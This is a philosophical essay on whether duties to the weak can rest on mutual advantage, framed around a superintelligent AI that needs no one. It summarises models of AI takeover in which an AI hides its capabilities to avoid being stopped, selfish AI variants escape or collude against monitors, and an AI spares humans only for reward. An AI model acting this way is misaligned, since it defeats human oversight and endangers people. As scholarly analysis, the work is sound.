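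People can also compete with one another. If two villages can supply the same zinc, each will undercut the other until neither gets more than it would without a deal. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on. This group stays above its baseline until the AI's independence reaches 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about anyone. At an independence of 0.5, everyone else already depends on the AI's concern for them. The gap arises because the example also gives the small group more bargaining power and less to lose in a conflict.

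### How much the AI would have to care

Once the AI is fully independent, every resource it leaves to people reduces its own output, so it will leave them enough only if it gives some weight to their welfare. Mohseni calls this weight "alignment" and represents it by α, with the remaining weight, 1 − α, on the AI's own output.

Leaving people the share *x*ₕ costs the AI κ*x*ₕ of its output and gives them a benefit of 0.63. The AI prefers this to leaving them nothing only if

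0.63α > (1 − α)κ*x*ₕ.

The required alignment is therefore at least κ*x*ₕ/(κ*x*ₕ + 0.63). Larger shares do not lower it, because people benefit less from each additional resource. When *x*ₕ is 0.1, the formula gives these values.

| Capability κ | Output the AI gives up | Minimum alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.99 |

An AI that could dictate the terms would need slightly more alignment, because it might prefer to leave people a small share rather than nothing or the full tenth. Under Mohseni's formula for that case, the required alignment is about 0.73 at a capability of 10 and 0.96 at 100.

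The alignment number depends on the units used to measure the AI's output and people's benefit, as Mohseni acknowledges, so an alignment of 0.99 does not mean that the AI is 99% benevolent. The trend matters more, and it depends on the AI having *insatiable goals*. As its capability grows, it must value extra resources more and more compared with what they are worth to people.

An AI with a limited goal, such as making a fixed number of paperclips, might have little use for more resources once it had reached that goal. When Mohseni assumes that the value of the AI's output does not grow with its capability, none of the combinations requires an alignment of 0.9 or more.

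Growth could also make it possible to satisfy people with fewer resources. If resources become more productive in human hands as fast as the AI becomes more capable, *x*ₕ falls at the same rate and the minimum alignment stays at 0.61. Mohseni accepts this but points out that people still need land, food and energy, and that technology can reduce these needs only to a limited extent.

The two models therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. Thompson's monopolist has a reason to hold back because it wants what people will produce, which is the dependence that Mohseni measures. Thompson says that a self-sufficient superintelligence would have little reason to steal, but this is true only if it also has no use for what people already have, such as land or energy.

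Even then, the being might harm people by accident, for example by polluting their air. Thompson suggests that people could pay it to pollute less. But it is hard to see what they could offer a being that needs nothing from them.

### Rising power and competing AI variants

An AI may need people now but expect to need them less later. Mohseni models this with two periods. After the first, people can stop the AI from becoming more capable, or let it continue and bargain again when it is stronger. Both sides might gain if it continued and left people a generous share. But once the AI is stronger, it has no reason to keep an earlier promise to share, so people may stop it even though that leaves both sides worse off.

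In Mohseni's example, the AI's capability rises from 2 to 100. If the AI does not care about people at all, people stop it in 65% of the later situations and both sides end up worse off as a result. That share rises to 86% at an alignment of 0.8, because the AI treats people better in the first period and they have more to lose by continuing. It falls to zero once alignment reaches 0.998. People may also misjudge how capable the AI is. If they would stop any highly capable AI, even one that cared about them would have a reason to hide its abilities.

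Thompson is more hopeful about promises. He points out that rulers have sometimes limited their own power so that their subjects would invest more, and suggests that a superintelligence might commit to a fixed tax rate or a cap on what it takes. It would gain from the extra output, but only as long as it needed that output.

Mohseni also considers AI systems that compete to grow. Suppose that some variants leave a tenth of their resources to people and others leave nothing, and that each variant grows in proportion to what it keeps. The selfish variants spread unless sanctions take at least a tenth of their resources on average. If monitors catch half of the selfish variants and take 30% of the resources of those caught, the selfish variants lose 15% on average and die out. If monitors catch only a fifth, the average loss is 6% and the selfish variants take over.

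The monitors may themselves be AI systems. If selfish variants do not report one another, detection becomes less likely as these variants spread. In the example with a 15% expected loss, selfish variants die out if they start as less than a third of the population and take over if they start as more.

The rivals Thompson describes take less so that people will stay in their territory, while Mohseni's variants do not need to attract anyone and gain by taking more. Whether competition protects people therefore depends, again, on whether the competitors need them.

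### Experiments with unequal players

Experiments cannot include a being stronger than all humans combined, but they can show how co-operation changes when one side has more to offer. *Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) studied this with a public goods game. In each round, two players receive some money and decide how much of it to put in a common pot. The experimenters multiply each player's contribution by that player's productivity, then divide the total equally between the players. Their combined earnings are highest if both contribute everything, but each is tempted to keep their own money and share in what the other contributes.

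The theory behind the experiment relies on a threat to stop contributing. Let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the players' incomes, *r*₁ and *r*₂ their productivities, and δ the chance of another round. As Hauser and colleagues show, player 1 has a reason to keep contributing everything only if

δ*r*₂*e*₂/2 ≥ (1 − *r*₁/2)*e*₁.

The left-hand side is what player 1 can expect to receive from player 2's contribution next round, and the right-hand side is what he saves by keeping his own money now. The same must hold for player 2 with the numbers reversed.

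Hauser and colleagues ran an online experiment with five versions of the game. The last column applies their condition to each version.

| Version | Incomes | Productivities | Pairs | Lowest chance of another round for full co-operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 50, 50 | 1.6, 1.6 | 42 | 0.25 |
| Unequal incomes only | 75, 25 | 1.6, 1.6 | 42 | 0.75 |
| Unequal productivities only | 50, 50 | 1.9, 1.3 | 40 | 0.37 |
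| Richer player is more productive | 75, 25 | 1.9, 1.3 | 39 | 0.23 |
| Richer player is less productive | 25, 75 | 1.9, 1.3 | 40 | Impossible |

The results broadly followed the theory. Pairs in which the richer player was more productive generated the largest gains. Most richer players in these pairs gave the same share of their income as their partners did, even when this meant giving three times as much. When the richer player was less productive, co-operation quickly broke down, and richer players often gave only the same amount as their partners.

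Two players can co-operate despite some inequality, but not when it is so extreme that the richer one would lose too little if the poorer one stopped contributing. When both players have a productivity of 1.6, full co-operation becomes impossible once one of them receives 80% of the income. When the richer player has a productivity of 1.9 and the poorer one 1.3, the limit rises to about 93%.

Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, tested the idea again with more than 1,600 in-person participants. In the two-player version of the same kind of game, people contributed about 70% of their income when the richer player was more productive and about 55% when the richer player was less productive. The first arrangement again produced the largest gains.

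But Wang and colleagues found that unequal incomes reduced total earnings, whichever player was more productive, in games where the group earned a fixed reward only if contributions reached a threshold. Players could reach the threshold in many ways, and inequality made it harder for them to agree on what each should give. Two sides may therefore fail to agree on terms even when both have something to offer.

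These experiments support the idea that a weaker party can influence a stronger one by withholding something it wants. They do not show how people would use overwhelming power, because the richest players received only three times as much as their partners, and nobody could take another player's money or order him to contribute.

### The master and his servant

Von Wright's master is a much older example of restraint based on usefulness. In *Duty*, the master respects and promotes his servant's welfare only as far as he thinks necessary to get better work from him.

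The master restrains himself out of prudence, without imposing on himself any duty to the servant. He may even order the servant to rest or see a doctor, but if he only wants better work, von Wright would not count this as imposing a duty for the servant's good.

The master's behaviour may look just like kindness until he no longer needs the servant's work. If the servant becomes permanently ill, or a machine can replace him, a prudent master no longer has a reason to feed him. Mohseni gives the example of horses and mules in the United States, whose population fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

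Thompson's taxing monopolist is harsher, since it takes part of what people produce and gives them nothing in return. Thompson calls this a kind of theft. In the Gifford Lectures, von Wright describes harming a neighbour as doing something the neighbour thinks unwanted, so by that description the monopolist regularly harms the people it taxes. It does as much harm as brings it the most zinc, and would take more if people went on producing as much, so it has not adopted a rule against harming people.

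The monopolist's subjects are still better off than if it had seized everything, and they may have good reason to encourage it to tax them instead. Taxation is therefore to their mutual advantage compared with seizure. But in his proviso Gauthier uses the monopolist's absence as the baseline, and by that standard only the monopolist gains.

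## Can uncertainty or an earlier commitment bind a being that no one can punish?

A being that neither needs people nor cares about them might still have a reason to spare them. It may have promised to do so while it was weak, or it may be unsure whether anything stronger exists.

### The Foole and his allies

In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, the fifteenth chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes answers a man he calls the Foole. The Foole accepts that people make covenants and that others may call it unjust to break them. But he asks whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable, especially when it wins a man so much that he can ignore other people's criticism and power. His example is seizing a kingdom. So the Foole is asking about someone who breaks his word to become something like a superman.

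Hobbes limits his answer to cases where the other party has already done his part, or where some power can make people comply. He argues that nobody is strong or clever enough to protect himself without allies. A man who openly says it is reasonable to deceive his helpers can join an alliance only if its members misjudge him, and he cannot count on that. If he gets away with it, he was lucky, which doesn't make what he did reasonable. Hobbes adds that a rebel cannot reasonably expect to win a throne, and that if he does, he teaches others to take it from him in the same way.

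Suppose a rebel would gain 100 by taking the throne and lose 50 by failing. He can then expect to gain from rebelling only if his chance of success is above one in three. Hobbes could plausibly say that most rebels' chances are worse than that, but an inventor who has tested his weapon may be almost certain of success.

While the inventor is still building the weapon, he needs other people to sell him food and metal, so Hobbes's answer gives him a reason to keep his word. Once the weapon works, he loses nothing if they expel him and nobody can use his own methods against him, so he no longer has that reason when his neighbours most need him to have it. Hobbes's answer may fail even earlier for a being much cleverer than its allies, because such a being might be able to predict and rely on their mistakes.

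### When it pays to keep agreements

Gauthier tries to give the Foole a better reason to keep his agreements. In *Morals by Agreement*, he distinguishes people who always do what is best for themselves at the time from *constrained maximizers*. A constrained maximizer does his part in a joint plan if the plan is roughly fair and he expects to do better under it than if everyone acted separately. He does his part even if the others have already done theirs, but he refuses to co-operate with people he expects to cheat.

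Gauthier asks when it is advantageous to be a constrained maximizer. Suppose two people meet in a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who cheats a co-operator gets 1 and his victim gets 0. If both co-operate, each gets 2/3, and if neither does, each gets 1/3. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximizers in the population, *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other and co-operate, and *q* the chance that a cheat exploits one of them. In every other meeting, neither person co-operates.

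A constrained maximizer starts from 1/3. He gains another 1/3 when he and a fellow co-operator recognise each other, and loses 1/3 when a cheat exploits him. On average he gets

1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3.

A cheat also starts from 1/3 and gains 2/3 whenever he exploits a co-operator, so he gets

1/3 + 2*rq*/3.

The constrained maximizer does better when *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* > 2*rq*, which simplifies to

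*p*/*q* > (*r* + 1)/*r*.

If half the population are constrained maximizers, *p* must be more than three times *q* for them to do better than cheats. With *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.2, the constrained maximizer gets 0.45 and the cheat 0.40. If cheats become twice as good at deceiving people, so that *q* = 0.4, the constrained maximizer gets only 0.42 and the cheat 0.47. When constrained maximizers are rare, they need to be much better at recognising each other. If they make up a tenth of the population, *p* must be more than 11 times *q*.

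These figures are for two parties who do equally badly without an agreement. A stronger party has less to gain from one. If he gets *d* without an agreement, the other payoffs stay the same and *r* is 1/2, he needs a ratio of 1/(2/3 − *d*). If he is so secure that a cheat cannot push him below *d*, the ratio falls to (1 − *d*)/(2/3 − *d*).

| What he gets without an agreement | Ratio needed if cheats can exploit him | Ratio needed if they cannot |
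|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 3 |
| 3/5 | 15 | 6 |
| 2/3 or more | No ratio is enough | No ratio is enough |

A being that is hard to exploit loses less by being disposed to cooperate, but that doesn't give it a reason to cooperate if it has nothing to gain. A superman who gets 2/3 or more by himself would do at least as well if he were disposed to cheat. Gauthier left out parties with nothing to contribute because of this same limit.

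The disposition also benefits a superman only if other people can detect it. If they cannot tell a trustworthy superman from a treacherous one, they will co-operate with the treacherous one just as often. Then *q* equals *p* and the ratio is 1, which is too low in every row of the table.

### A promise made in the desert

A being that will one day be a superman may need help before then. Its position would resemble that of the man in Parfit's hitchhiker, an example named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. The man is dying in the desert when a selfish driver comes by. The driver, who is very good at reading faces, will take him to town only if he believes the man will pay him when they arrive. The man has no money with him, and in town nobody could make him pay.

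If the man is the kind of person who would pay, he loses some money but lives. If he is not, the driver sees this and leaves him to die. He is therefore better off being someone who pays, although once he reaches town, he would be better off keeping the money.

Suppose the inventor runs out of food before he finishes his weapon. The farmers offer to feed him for the winter if he promises never to take their land, and they can tell whether he means it. He gets the food only if he would keep the promise. In the spring he finishes the weapon and could then take the land without risk.

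The fact that it was useful for the inventor to be someone who would keep his promise doesn't show that he should keep it. A town might give its guard a drug that makes him attack any intruder, whatever the odds, and publicize it to deter robbers. Taking the drug could be sensible. But if an army that hasn't heard of the drug invades, the guard will gain nothing by attacking and will die. Someone who judges each act by its consequences will say that keeping the promise is now as useless to the inventor as attacking is to the guard.

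Gauthier's defenders can reply that the cases differ. The guard gains nothing from this army by being the kind of man who attacks, whereas the inventor is alive because the farmers correctly predicted that he would keep his word. If that gives him a reason to keep it, he still has that reason after he becomes powerful. The farmers would also have a claim on him, because they kept him alive in return for his promise. This is closer to a duty to the weak than anything fear of a stronger being could provide.

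However, the claim covers only people whose help he needed, and only if they would have refused to help a man who was going to betray them. If the farmers would have fed anyone who looked hungry, his future conduct made no difference. He may also be able to change his character once he has the weapon. Mohseni's model, in which a growing AI has no reason to keep an earlier promise to share, leaves out dispositions of this kind. But people could rely on such a disposition only if they could read the AI as well as the driver reads faces.

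They also cannot assume that a being must be trustworthy to become powerful. The inventor, for example, might have got his food by stealing it. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* distinguishes a strategy that is best given what an agent knows when it chooses from one that turns out best. It also points out that agents who follow a theory that recommends keeping such promises may not acquire more resources than other agents.

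### Promises nobody made

If the inventor needed no help, he made no promise. Gauthier's theory relies on a hypothetical bargain rather than an actual promise, but the bargain the inventor would have made depends on the circumstances we imagine for him. He would have promised almost anything if he had been starving, but he might have promised nothing if he had been born a king. Anyone who wants to bind him to one of these bargains must explain why it matters more than the others.

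One suggestion is to ask what rule a strong man would have chosen before he knew whether he would be strong or weak. In the valley example, a strong man gains 2 by harming a weak one, who loses 5. Someone with an even chance of being either would lose 1.5 on average if the strong harmed the weak, so he would choose a rule against it. Rawls used a similar device, the "veil of ignorance", to work out what justice requires.

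The inventor, however, knows which of the two he is. He may decide to ignore this knowledge if he wants to be fair, but if he only wants land, his aims give him no reason to. The suggestion therefore assumes a concern for fairness that Gauthier had hoped to derive from self-interest.

### Good's rule

Even a being that made no promises may wonder whether it is the strongest. The statistician I. J. Good is credited with a rule for this situation: treat your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. Seneca had given Roman slave-owners almost the same advice.

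A selfish being would follow the rule only if it thought that any stronger being might treat it based on how it treats weaker ones. Suppose it would gain *G* by harming people, and there is a chance ε that something stronger would make it lose *L* for doing so. It does better to spare them when ε*L* > *G*. If *G* is 100 and *L* is a million, a chance of one in ten thousand would make it indifferent.

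But a stronger being might have other tastes. It might admire ruthlessness, or want the land that people live on cleared for some purpose of its own. If there is a chance δ that it would impose the same loss for *sparing* people, the condition becomes

(ε − δ)*L* > *G*.

If the two chances are equal, the doubt gives the being no reason to prefer kindness or cruelty, however large *L* is. For Good's rule to work, therefore, a superior must be possible and the being must have some evidence that superiors are more likely to punish cruelty than kindness.

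### The cosmic host

In the draft manuscript *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that superiors probably exist. He uses "cosmic host" for the beings, whatever they are, whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. They might be civilisations that span galaxies, superintelligences, gods, or whoever runs the simulation if our world is one. Bostrom thinks a host is likely because one could exist in several independent ways. For example, an infinite universe would contain infinitely many advanced civilisations.

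Most of these beings could never reach us, but Bostrom suggests they might still influence us by predicting how we will behave and adjusting what they do in places they control and we care about. He also thinks they may have norms, as people do, and that a superintelligence would be better than we are at working out what those norms require.

Bostrom separates prudential from moral reasons to respect such norms. The prudential reasons depend on what the host might do to us or for us, and he expects superintelligences to act on them. He thinks a superintelligence may ignore the moral reasons unless it already has moral motives. He also notes that some prudential reasons depend on uncertainty that may not last. A superman who explored the universe and found nobody stronger might stop being careful.

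The norms also might not protect the weak. Bostrom says the host might care about the welfare of individuals in places it does not control. But he also considers norms that give more weight to powerful civilisations, and he warns people not to insist that their own interests prevail. If the host's norms came from a bargain among the strong, weak creatures might be left out of it, as they are left out of Gauthier's. A superintelligence that obeyed those norms would be careful about the host but might do nothing for people.

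In one of Bostrom's moral examples, everyone else in a sleeping compartment on a train asks you to leave the window open. You may have a moral reason to do so even if you are strong enough to have your way. Bostrom uses the example to argue for deferring to the host, but a superman would have the same kind of reason to respect the wishes of people on Earth. That reason doesn't depend on what others could do to him, so it lies outside a morality of mutual advantage.

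### Rulers who never meet

Distant beings might also co-operate without punishment. Suppose Ada and Ben each leave the decision whether to raid to a copy of the same computer program, and the copies cannot communicate. Both copies will make the same choice. Each farmer gets −3 if they raid and 0 if they refrain. A program that took this into account would refrain, although neither copy affects the other.

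Two supermen who rule different galaxies might be in a similar position. The first wants as many statues as possible and the second wants people to survive, and both care about what happens in every galaxy. Sparing the people in the first galaxy would mean two fewer statues there, while the second superman could build three statues and give up little that he cares about. If the two reason alike, each can treat his own willingness to help as evidence that the other will help too. If both help, the first ends up with one more statue overall, and the people in his galaxy survive.

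This requires each ruler to believe that the other exists, to know roughly what the other wants, and to care about events he will never see. They must also reason similarly enough that one ruler's choice is evidence about the other's. Even then, the people in the first galaxy are not parties to the arrangement. If the second ruler had wanted pyramids instead, the first might have cleared people away to build them.

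The underlying theory is also controversial. Under functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, an agent should choose as if it were deciding what its way of reasoning produces wherever it occurs. A philosophy journal rejected their paper on the theory, and *On Functional Decision Theory* publishes the report of a referee who thinks the theory is wrong. On the more traditional view, only the effects an agent causes should matter, so neither ruler has a reason to help the other.

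### Paying an AI that may be in a simulation

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, defends a more practical scheme. Some civilisations may keep control of their AI systems. They could later simulate worlds where an AI has taken over, and reward the simulated AI if it lets its people live. An AI that really has taken over could not tell whether it was in one of these simulations, so it might spare people to get the reward. Matolcsi traces the idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson, and notes that the book *Superintelligence* briefly discusses it as "anthropic capture".

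Suppose all worlds are the same size and people keep control in a share *a* of them. Each of these worlds sets aside resources *R* for rewards, and sparing people costs an AI *c* in each of the others. An AI that values resources equally wherever they are does better by sparing people if

*aR* > (1 − *a*)*c*.

Running more simulations does not help, because the survivors must divide the same *R* among more copies of the AI. If people keep control in a tenth of worlds, *R* must be more than nine times *c*. That is easy if people ask for only a trillionth of their world's resources. But if they ask for half, each surviving civilisation would have to give more than four and a half worlds' resources, and it has only one world, so the scheme can at best secure a small refuge for people.

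Matolcsi was replying to Soares's "Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things", which argues that such ideas will not save people, because an AI gains by co-operating only if what the other side does depends on what the AI will do. If Ben will leave Ada's barn alone whatever happens, she may as well raid his. People who rush to build a dangerous AI because their rivals are close behind would build it even if it were going to betray them, so it has nothing to repay. They could strike a real bargain only if they understood its mind well enough to know that it would keep its side. But with that much understanding, they could probably build an AI that cared about them.

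The simulation scheme avoids part of this objection, because the survivors make the offer and can check the simulated AI's behaviour. But they still have to want to reward it, when they could spend the same resources on their own people or reward AIs for something else. And if they threaten to punish a simulated AI that kills its people, a sophisticated AI might ignore the threat, since giving in to threats encourages more of them.

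The AI might also find out that it is not in a simulation. A real world contains far more computing power than anyone could fit inside a simulated one, so an AI could test whether its world is real by solving problems that need enormous computation. Sparing one star system would use only about one part in 10²⁴ of the resources it could reach, but it would still refuse to spare one if it were sure enough that nobody would reward it. Being that sure would be like correctly predicting about eighty coin tosses in a row. Soares thinks a superintelligence could reach that certainty. One objection is that a young AI would have to know more about what real worlds look like than the mature civilisations that design the simulations.

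Defenders of the scheme also compare it to insurance. Before civilisations know whether they will lose control of AI, they would all gain by agreeing that those that keep control will pay to save those that don't. Critics reply that a careless civilisation is a bad risk, and that careful ones have no reason to insure it. The careless civilisation could offer to pay more if it survived, but that offer would be worth very little if it was almost certain to fail, and its people would then have to rely on other civilisations' charity.

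Neither side thinks that clever reasoning would make an AI kind. They disagree about whether anyone would offer it enough in return for leaving people a small refuge, and whether it would believe the offer. The scheme deserves some weight because the refuge would use so little of the AI's resources, but it is a poor substitute for an AI that cares about people.

### Duties to the weak and fear of the strong

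If a being stronger than the superman did exist, it could impose a duty on him by commanding him, with an effective threat, to spare people. He would owe that duty to the people themselves if the stronger being wanted them to be safe for their own sake. If it only wanted to go on studying them, he would owe the duty only to the stronger being, just as a servant told to look after his master's horses owes that duty to the master.

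A stronger being that might exist but has commanded nothing cannot impose any duty. The superman may spare people in case such a being is watching, but he would do so out of prudence, and only while he remained unsure.

A superman who isn't certain that he is the strongest cannot so easily dismiss von Wright's question of why others should not satisfy their wants at his expense. He may calculate that he is probably safe, or he may come to see weaker people as he would want a stronger being to see him, and begin to care what happens to them. In that case, he would have a self-imposed duty to spare them, which would remain even if he later learned that he had been the strongest all along.

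## Does the exclusion show that the theory is false?

Suppose a superman knows that nothing stronger than him exists. He needs nobody, has promised nothing and cares about no one. He kills everybody in a valley because their chimneys spoil his view. Most people would say that he has terribly wronged them, but on von Wright's account he has broken no moral duty.

Many philosophers think that a result like this is a reason to reject the theory. Their objection has two premises and a conclusion:

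- An irresistible being that slaughtered people for its own convenience would wrong them.
- If all moral duties came from mutual advantage, it would not wrong them.
- So not all moral duties come from mutual advantage.

The conclusion follows from the premises. A defender of mutual advantage must therefore either deny that the killing wrongs anyone or accept that some moral duties have another source.

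A contractarian does not have to call the killing just. As Stark (2009) explains in *Contractarianism and cooperation*, contractarians who derive justice from bargaining think that people have claims of justice only under principles that it is in their interest to accept. Where there are no such principles, conduct is neither just nor unjust. A contractarian can still say that the killing is a catastrophe and that everybody has good reason to fight the killer, but cannot say that it violated a claim of justice the victims had.

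### Rawls and Barry on bargaining power

Rawls thought theories of this kind go wrong even when no one is too strong to resist. Stark illustrates the point with two people, Marty and Mary, who will receive 100 dollars if they agree how to divide it and nothing if they don't. Marty is desperate for money and Mary hardly cares, so she insists on 75 dollars, and he accepts 25 because it is better than nothing. Both gain, but Rawls denies that this makes the division just. In his view, people accept principles of justice to avoid settling disputes by force and cunning, so a division that reflects Mary's bargaining strength cannot be what justice requires.

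Unlike Mary, a superman has nothing to gain from an agreement, so his neighbours can demand nothing from him. Someone who already objects to the 75 dollars will see the superman's freedom as a more extreme case of the same fault.

In *Theories of Justice*, Barry distinguishes two ideas of where justice comes from. One is that everyone gains from limits on the pursuit of self-interest, and the other is that justice is a kind of impartiality. According to *Someone Else's Shoes*, a review of the book in the London Review of Books, a theorist who starts from people's existing preferences and works out their mutual advantage has to concede that an unequal start produces an unequal result. But people usually appeal to justice most urgently where power is most unequal. A slave needs a claim against his master more than one merchant needs a claim against another, yet under the theory the slave's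 claim is weaker.

Rawls's remedy in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) was the veil of ignorance, which stops people from using their strength to get better terms. But he also adopted Hume's condition of rough equality, which, taken literally, would release the superman from justice in his theory too.

Stark argues that the condition is redundant in Rawls's theory. For Rawls, people have claims because they are persons, meaning that they have a sense of justice and can form an idea of a good life. People who choose principles without knowing how strong they are cannot base their choice on their relative strength. Stark retains reciprocity, but only among people who can co-operate. On her reading, the superman's neighbours have claims of justice because they are persons, however weak they are.

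### Infants, animals and disabled people

Critics of mutual advantage can use a real case instead of an imaginary superman. An adult alone with a baby has about as little to fear from the baby as von Wright's giant has from everyone else.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lectured on this theme in *Beyond the Social Contract* (2003) and developed it in her book *Frontiers of Justice*. As The Hedgehog Review's *Human Dignity and Justice* (2007) summarises her case, contract theorists assume that rational parties, equal in power and resources, form a society for mutual advantage. They also assume that justice applies only to those who make the contract or, in Haksar's terms, that only moral agents are moral recipients. This leaves out animals and people with severe disabilities, who take no part in making it. Nussbaum drops the assumption that justice applies only among rough equals. She thinks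 people co-operate from many motives, including a love of justice and compassion for those who have too little to live decently.

Allen Buchanan, in "Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice" (1990), contrasts theories that give claims only to contributors with theories that base claims on features of the person, such as needs. He also points out that who can contribute depends on how a society organises its work. A person who cannot walk may be unable to work in a town full of stairs but able to work in one with ramps. Schmidtz (2012), in *The Limits of Reciprocity*, quotes Buchanan's complaint that theorists of justice as reciprocity have no way to judge the choice of "the fundamental framework for cooperation", a choice that decides who counts as a contributor.

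A superman could choose to stop needing anybody else. Suppose he needs farmers to grow his food and therefore has a reason to treat them well. He then builds machines that do their work and takes their land. The farmers now have nothing to offer him, so on a strict contractarian view he owes them nothing, even though he made them useless.

Von Wright's theory treats the weak differently than Gauthier's does. By his test, a person belongs to the moral community if he could lose more by being harmed than he could gain by harming others. Suppose *x* and *y* could each gain by taking a baby's food. Using the earlier figures, the baby could lose 10 and could gain nothing by harming them, so it passes. If membership is a matter of fact and does not depend on agreement, babies and severely disabled people belong to the community. Von Wright writes only about humans, but a cow would also pass this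 test, since farmers gain by killing it.

Membership does not give the baby a protector. *x* loses nothing when *y* harms the baby, so he has no selfish reason to join anyone in commanding *y* to stop. The outer way, which makes selfish people restrain one another, therefore does not protect the baby. The baby depends on people who love it, or who want everyone to have the protection they want for themselves.

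### Accepting the result

Von Wright accepts that the superman has no moral duty to spare his neighbours. Jan Narveson, a libertarian philosopher who defends contractarianism, similarly thinks that animals have no rights against people, because people have nothing to gain from an agreement with them. He thinks infants and severely disabled people are protected indirectly, because others have an interest in their safety. In *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, Eriksson (2022) replies that this leaves gaps, since a severely disabled person may outlive the parents who loved him and have nobody to take their place.

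Gauthier is equally firm in his advice to trust "theory rather than intuition", which Van Schoelandt (2022) quotes in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*. He tells readers whose intuitions conflict with the theory to ask how much weight such an objection can have if morality is to be part of rational choice.

A defender can also try to explain the intuitions away. Hume remarked that a general rule "reaches beyond those instances, from which it arose". People learn the rule against killing among neighbours who could kill them. They may then apply it to giants out of habit, even though the reason for it no longer applies. If so, they would think the slaughter wrong even if the theory were true.

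But the same explanation would discredit the judgment that it is wrong to kill an orphaned baby, and few people would give that up. Contractarians also often support their theory by pointing out that it yields familiar rules, such as those against theft and broken promises. Those who do must also count its conflicts with common moral judgments as evidence against it.

Von Wright could also reply that he is only proposing how to use the phrase "moral duty". But someone who wants to describe what the superman did to the valley needs words for a wrong done to particular people, and von Wright's definitions do not supply them.

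### Humanity without justice

Another defence is to limit the theory to justice and condemn the killing on other moral grounds. Hume does this when he holds that the laws of humanity protect creatures too weak to resist. Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, argues that critics underestimate this kind of protection.

Sugden relies on Hume's earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, where "justice" is simply the usual name for rules about property and promises. Hume thinks a father has a duty to look after his children and a rich man has a duty to share some of his surplus with people in need. Sugden sees no sign that Hume thought these duties weaker than the duty to repay a debt. In eighteenth-century Britain, the law required every parish to support its destitute inhabitants. On this reading, humanity and justice differ in the feelings that produce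 them, and a duty of humanity may be as strict as a duty of justice.

Rawls made a similar concession about his own theory, writing that people should not expect "any account of justice, to cover all cases of right and wrong". Nussbaum does not accept that a duty of humanity is enough. She claims that animals are owed justice, not only moral concern. According to Cochrane, in *Justice, Democracy and the Political Turn in Animal Ethics*, this claim helped start a new movement in writing about animals.

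If the limited theory is correct, the slaughter is wrong because it is inhumane. The objection then fails against Hume, who never claimed that all moral duties come from mutual advantage. Von Wright can't use this defence without adding to his theory, because on his account a being that cares about nobody has no duty to be merciful.

Hume's duty of humanity may also not apply to every superman. Hume says that neglecting such a duty is immoral because it proves that we lack "the natural sentiments of humanity". A human inventor who slaughtered the people of a valley would show that he lacked feelings that people normally have. A being from another species might never have had such feelings, and lacking them might not be a defect in it. People would still be horrified if it did the same. Whether their horror is enough to give it a duty depends on whether Hume is describing how people judge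 one another or how they would judge any being.

### Vanderschraaf's game

In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011), Peter Vanderschraaf tries to protect the weak within a theory of mutual advantage. He argues that critics wrongly assume a "Contribution Requirement", under which only people who contribute to the gains from co-operation may share in them. He uses a game to show that self-interested people could do without this requirement.

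Eriksson describes the version of the game in Vanderschraaf's later book, *Strategic Justice*. The players meet in pairs over many rounds, with a different partner each time. In each pair, a provider produces a good and decides how much to offer a recipient. An active recipient can reject the offer, which destroys the good for both players. An inactive recipient can only take what the provider gives. Chance assigns the roles, so a player may be a provider in one round and an inactive recipient in the next.

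Players follow a rule that sorts them into innocent and guilty. A provider must offer half to any innocent partner and nothing to a guilty one. He becomes guilty if he offers an innocent partner less than half. Active recipients accept offers from innocent providers and reject even generous offers from guilty ones. An inactive recipient can't punish a greedy provider, but the provider's later partners can.

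Under Vanderschraaf's assumptions, everyone does better when providers share equally with all innocent recipients than when they share only with active ones. He also considers a player who meets only inactive recipients whenever he is a provider. Even this player gains from the rule of sharing with everyone if he is inactive himself more than 29.29% of the time.

Sugden offers a simpler game that works similarly. He modelled it on a practice in some British working-class communities before the welfare state, where workers held a collection for anyone who fell ill. Suppose that each month one of ten workers, picked at random, is ill. Each contribution costs the giver 1 and is worth 3 to the person who is ill. Two of the ten can never contribute. The table shows each worker's expected gain per month.

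| Rule | Each of the eight able workers | Each of the two vulnerable workers |
|---|---|---|
| No collections | 0 | 0 |
| Collections only for able workers | 1.4 | 0 |
| Collections for everyone | 1.2 | 2.4 |

A worker who fails to make a required contribution loses his good standing, and the others will not help him until he has made one. If an able worker skips the collection for a vulnerable colleague, he saves 1. But if there is a 90% chance that the scheme lasts another month, he can expect to lose at least 0.9 × 0.1 × 21 = 1.89, because he may be the next to fall ill and the seven other able workers will give him nothing. They will be willing to punish him, since they do it by keeping their money.

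Eriksson objects that the able would do better still by leaving out people who can never contribute. In the example, they would each get 1.4 instead of 1.2. Selfish people could usually tell easily who is permanently unable to contribute, so they could write the rule to exclude them. With the right punishments, they could sustain almost any rule, but this does not explain why they would choose one that leaves them worse off. Eriksson thinks that if Vanderschraaf simply adds the requirement to protect the vulnerable, he no longer has a theory of mutual advantage.

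Sugden agrees that the able gain nothing from their relationship with the vulnerable. He suggests the able might include the vulnerable anyway, out of humanity or because the rule "everyone who is not sick should contribute" easily becomes "everyone who is not sick should contribute if they can". Once they have such a rule, self-interest helps to keep it going.

Van Schoelandt separates three possible complaints: that a mutual-advantage theory cannot protect the vulnerable, that it does not guarantee their protection, and that it probably will not protect them. A game can answer only the first. He also distinguishes getting the benefits of justice from being owed them. The able workers might owe it to one another to contribute to every collection, without owing anything to the colleagues who receive the money.

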